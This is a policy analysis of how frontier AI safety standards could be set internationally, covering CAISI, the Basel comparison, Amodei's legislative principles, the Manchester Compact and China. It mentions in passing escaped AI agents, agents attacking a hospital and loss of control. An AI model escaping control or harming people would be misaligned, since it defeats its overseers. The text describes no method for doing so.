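### Three arrangements from 2024

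The 2024 brief considers three groups of countries that could write frontier standards together, and rates each on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. A responsive group can work quickly and revise its standards when the technology changes. Legitimacy requires the relevant countries to endorse the standards and a wide range of people to take part, without industry capturing the process. A group with expertise has enough technical knowledge to write standards that people can use and check.

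| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries, including the United States and Britain, and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| The broad membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

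The brief recommends that safety institutes work in all three groups so that the standards fit together.

Events have supported the brief's view of what the United States and China could agree on. Their most concrete step so far is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is close to the brief's example. Both countries can benefit from a quick warning about an escaped AI agent without agreeing on how AI companies should operate.

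The high rating for the Seoul group's responsiveness now looks generous, because the Network has much the same members and its first guidance leaves out agents, which have caused the most serious incidents of 2026. The Network has also agreed on testing methods, but not on the safety thresholds that the brief described as a good fit for the Seoul group.

According to the brief, these countries would share values and an appetite for risk, which was more plausible in 2024. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Two months later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international guardrails. The two governments may not agree on what should happen when a model passes a chemistry test, although their testers can still agree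 on how to score it.

### What CAISI can do

OpenAI wants CAISI to lead the international work. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as a small office with strong technical staff and very little influence. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, and its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

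The White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. An international body would find it hard to rely on a lead institute that can't publish its results.

CAISI had about $15 million for the year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year $10 million loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's budget was about $10 million a year, probably because it left out the loan, and that UK AISI's was eight times that. Both comparisons put UK AISI's budget at $80–90 million.

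Since July, CAISI has published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI and taken a new name that mentions superintelligence. The August review framework also provides for CAISI to have 30 days with closed models before release, but access is still voluntary, and the November figure doesn't indicate any increase in funding.

Congress has several ways to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire an auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

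### How a standard gains force without a treaty

Governments can gradually adopt a standard without formally making it law. The EU's Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines on interpreting the AI Act are both voluntary. But the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models and says it will follow its own guidelines (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). A company that ignores both documents has to persuade the Commission that it complied with the Act in some other way.

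Laws can also converge without a standards body coordinating them, because legislators copy each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills share core priorities with international approaches and are influencing plans for a federal law. But such laws tend to agree on broad duties, such as publishing a safety framework, without specifying the exact test a model must pass.

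Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a country that regulates a product should generally base its rules on relevant international standards. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a standard doesn't count as international if countries can join the body that issued it only by invitation. A standard from the ten-member Network might fail that test, while one from ISO would probably pass. The WTO rules cover goods, and it is unclear whether a downloaded model counts as a good.

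Procurement can work sooner. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate for some contracts. A ministry could similarly buy only AI services whose models have passed a recognised test. This wouldn't bind an open-weight developer that sells nothing to governments, but it would influence which model a company hosts for the ministry. If Qwen had passed a recognised test and a rival model hadn't, the company would have a good reason to choose Qwen. That could give Qwen's Chinese developer a reason to have its models tested, without any agreement with Beijing.

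Insurers may also require tests. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to start a fire. An insurer covering a hospital's AI agent would similarly want to know whether the agent will delete patient records. But insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base their prices. Criminals won't buy insurance, and a developer that gives its model away may have little money to lose in a lawsuit, so it may have little reason to buy insurance either.

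Finally, countries can accept each other's test results. About thirty countries do this for the security of computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. Since 2014 they have generally accepted results only up to a fairly basic level of assurance, and each country can insist on its own tests for more sensitive uses. AI testing may develop the same way. Singapore might accept Canada's result for a model's chemistry exam but repeat a test of whether the model can attack Singapore's power grid.

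### The Basel comparison

Banking has had international standards without a treaty for decades. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and left foreign banks unpaid, the central banks of a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its decisions have no legal force, but members promise to put its standards into their own rules, and many countries outside the committee have copied the standards.

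The best-known standard, agreed in 1988, required banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank that lent €100 million to companies, at a weight of 100%, needed €8 million of capital, while the same amount in home loans, at 50%, required €4 million. A supervisor in Tokyo could read a German bank's ratio and know roughly what it meant.

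Countries had a strong incentive to join in. A bank needs permission to open a branch abroad, and the host country can refuse if it distrusts the bank's home supervisor. The United States wrote such a check into law in 1991. Since 2012 the committee has also published reviews of whether members' rules match its standards. China, which had joined in 2009, got the top grade in 2013. The following year the committee published its finding that the EU's rules were "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, though it had no power to fine the EU.

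The standards have also failed in ways that are relevant to AI. From 2004 the committee let large banks estimate many of their own risks, and some of their estimates were implausibly low. In 2017 it agreed on a floor, set at 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated by the standard method. If the standard method gives a bank €100 million in risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives €50 million, using the model would reduce the capital it needs from €8 million to €4 million. The floor raises that to €5.8 million. A frontier standard could similarly let developers run their own tests but require them to act on a public test if its result was worse.

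The 2017 reforms also show how slow this process can be. American regulators didn't propose their version until 2023, and Britain postponed most of its own until 2027. The thresholds for which banks must follow the rules also caused trouble. The United States had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the committee's main rule on holding enough cash and easily sold assets because of its size and type of business. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day in March 2023, and the bank failed.

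AI lacks much of what made the Basel banking standards work. AI developers have no equivalent of the capital ratio, which banks could calculate from audited accounts. Bank supervisors could also close a bank before the Basel Committee existed, while CAISI can't require developers to show it a model.

Control over market access is the hardest part of the Basel model to copy. A government can shut out a foreign bank or a paid AI service far more easily than a downloadable file. A Basel-style arrangement could therefore put real pressure on closed developers and large hosts, but much less on a developer abroad that only publishes weights.

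### Voluntary promises or legislation

OpenAI's September standards would bind nobody unless governments adopted them. A week after OpenAI published them, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers companies' internal controls and outside auditors, and NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. Its signatories include open-weight developers, since Meta and Nvidia publish model weights, but no Chinese ones.

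Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, welcomes the accord's support for placing outside evaluators inside companies. But he thinks voluntary promises are too fragile, because one company backing out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In June Amodei had already called for an agency like the one that certifies American aircraft. His new essay proposes five principles for legislation:

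1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
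5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that reached them without good enough safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the powers to block models as close to a licence to train, because the agency could use them even without an imminent danger. These powers go much further than OpenAI's June blueprint, under which CAISI could only make recommendations. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research into more capable models. He now prefers thresholds because a company can get past them by making its model safer.

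In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei said he wanted the same tests for open and closed models. The new principles would still affect the two differently, because blocking an open-weight model is useful only before its weights are public.

The waiting period has a similar weakness. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 March and publishes its weights the next day. The law would stop the company from using the model to improve its successors until 30 April at the earliest. A laboratory in another country could download it on 2 March and immediately use it to improve its own models. To work for open weights, the waiting period would have to delay publication too.

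Anthropic is testing a shorter waiting period on itself. It plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later models, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei suggests for the law. It has also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This shows that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but not that a start-up could.

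### Objections to Amodei's plan

Amodei's critics disagree about whether he asks for too much or too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after Amodei's September essay, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

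thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much effect as they stand. Companies already test their models, and a determined one could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework for California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own use. He also thinks outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised. An inspector is of limited use if the company can decide which rooms to unlock.

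Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative website, objects that the law would bind only American laboratories while Chinese ones kept publishing strong models. It also suggests that Anthropic's associates would do the audits. It offers no proof of this, but few people can test frontier models, and government licensing wouldn't increase their number.

The same piece repeats a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, the law would cover many more open-weight developers than California's, which has a threshold ten times higher. The piece also quotes Amodei as saying that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies.

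Amodei's main answer to the problem of China is to keep advanced chips away from it. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. These restrictions could give American companies time to be careful. They might slow the training of the next Kimi model but would do little about the Kimi models people already have.

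Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says legislation has largely stalled in Congress but could move after Democrats take control of both houses in January. Trump could still veto it. Legislators also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would override them and set up a private market for checking companies' safety work. ARI, an American advocacy group, says this leaves a serious gap in oversight. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and thinks that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Continued exposure to lawsuits would also give insurers a reason to keep caring about standards.

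### Britain's Manchester Compact

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, includes both the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relayed a Politico report in September that Burnham would use Britain's year in charge to broker a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. The British government has since confirmed the plan. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Burnham promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

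- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The wording is broad enough for many governments to accept. The last guardrail could still create problems for open-weight developers if it applied to every capable model rather than only to models with dangerous abilities.

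Burnham has given AISI the job of adding detail, and it is due to publish new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. In a letter to Burnham, AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If nobody has a method that works, a standard can't simply require developers to use one, and may instead have to specify when they should stop.

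A G20 agreement wouldn't be law, but it could still help. In 2010, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in Seoul endorsed the Basel Committee's new bank capital rules, which put pressure on governments to adopt them. The committee had already written those rules, and Britain would need equally detailed AI standards for the leaders to endorse.

The leaders wouldn't sign the compact until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the best models will be able to complete hacking tasks almost six times as long by the summit as a year earlier. The United States would also have to agree, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

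### Whether the standards would reach China

Most leading open-weight models come from China, so a standard that Chinese developers ignored would miss much of what it was meant to cover. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States and China agreed to the incident channel and to a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Reuters. Washington calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. It matters more whether both sides agree on what counts as an incident.

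A hotline is also much narrower than a standard. Washington could use it to warn Beijing that an American company's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, or Beijing could warn Washington of the reverse, but it wouldn't require either country to test a model before release. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, Hot Air reports. His plan combined cooperation on safety with tighter export controls, which Beijing has little reason to welcome.

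China also writes its own standards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, helped draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI services. The standard covers training data, the model and safety assessments, but doesn't mention frontier risks such as biological weapons or loss of control.

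Chinese experts have since moved closer to the subjects Western institutes discuss. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and the British Standards Institution. The report calls for comparable safety tests, ways to verify developers' promises, shared incident reporting, and joint arrangements for agents and open models. It defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and proposes that each party's responsibilities depend on its actual control over a model. For open-weight models, hosts and deployers would therefore have more responsibility after release.

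It is an expert report and doesn't represent the Chinese government's position. It reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The share was also below 30% for overseeing open-source AI and for data and supply-chain security. Many governments would have to set up an office to receive incident reports before they could agree on a common form.

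Verification would be difficult even if China and the United States agreed on every test. Hot Air is probably right that Chinese companies would not let Western auditors into their laboratories, and American companies are unlikely to admit Chinese ones. Without such visits, foreign institutes can't see how a company trained a model or what happened inside its laboratory. They can currently download and test Chinese open-weight models, but China's draft export controls could end that for the largest ones.
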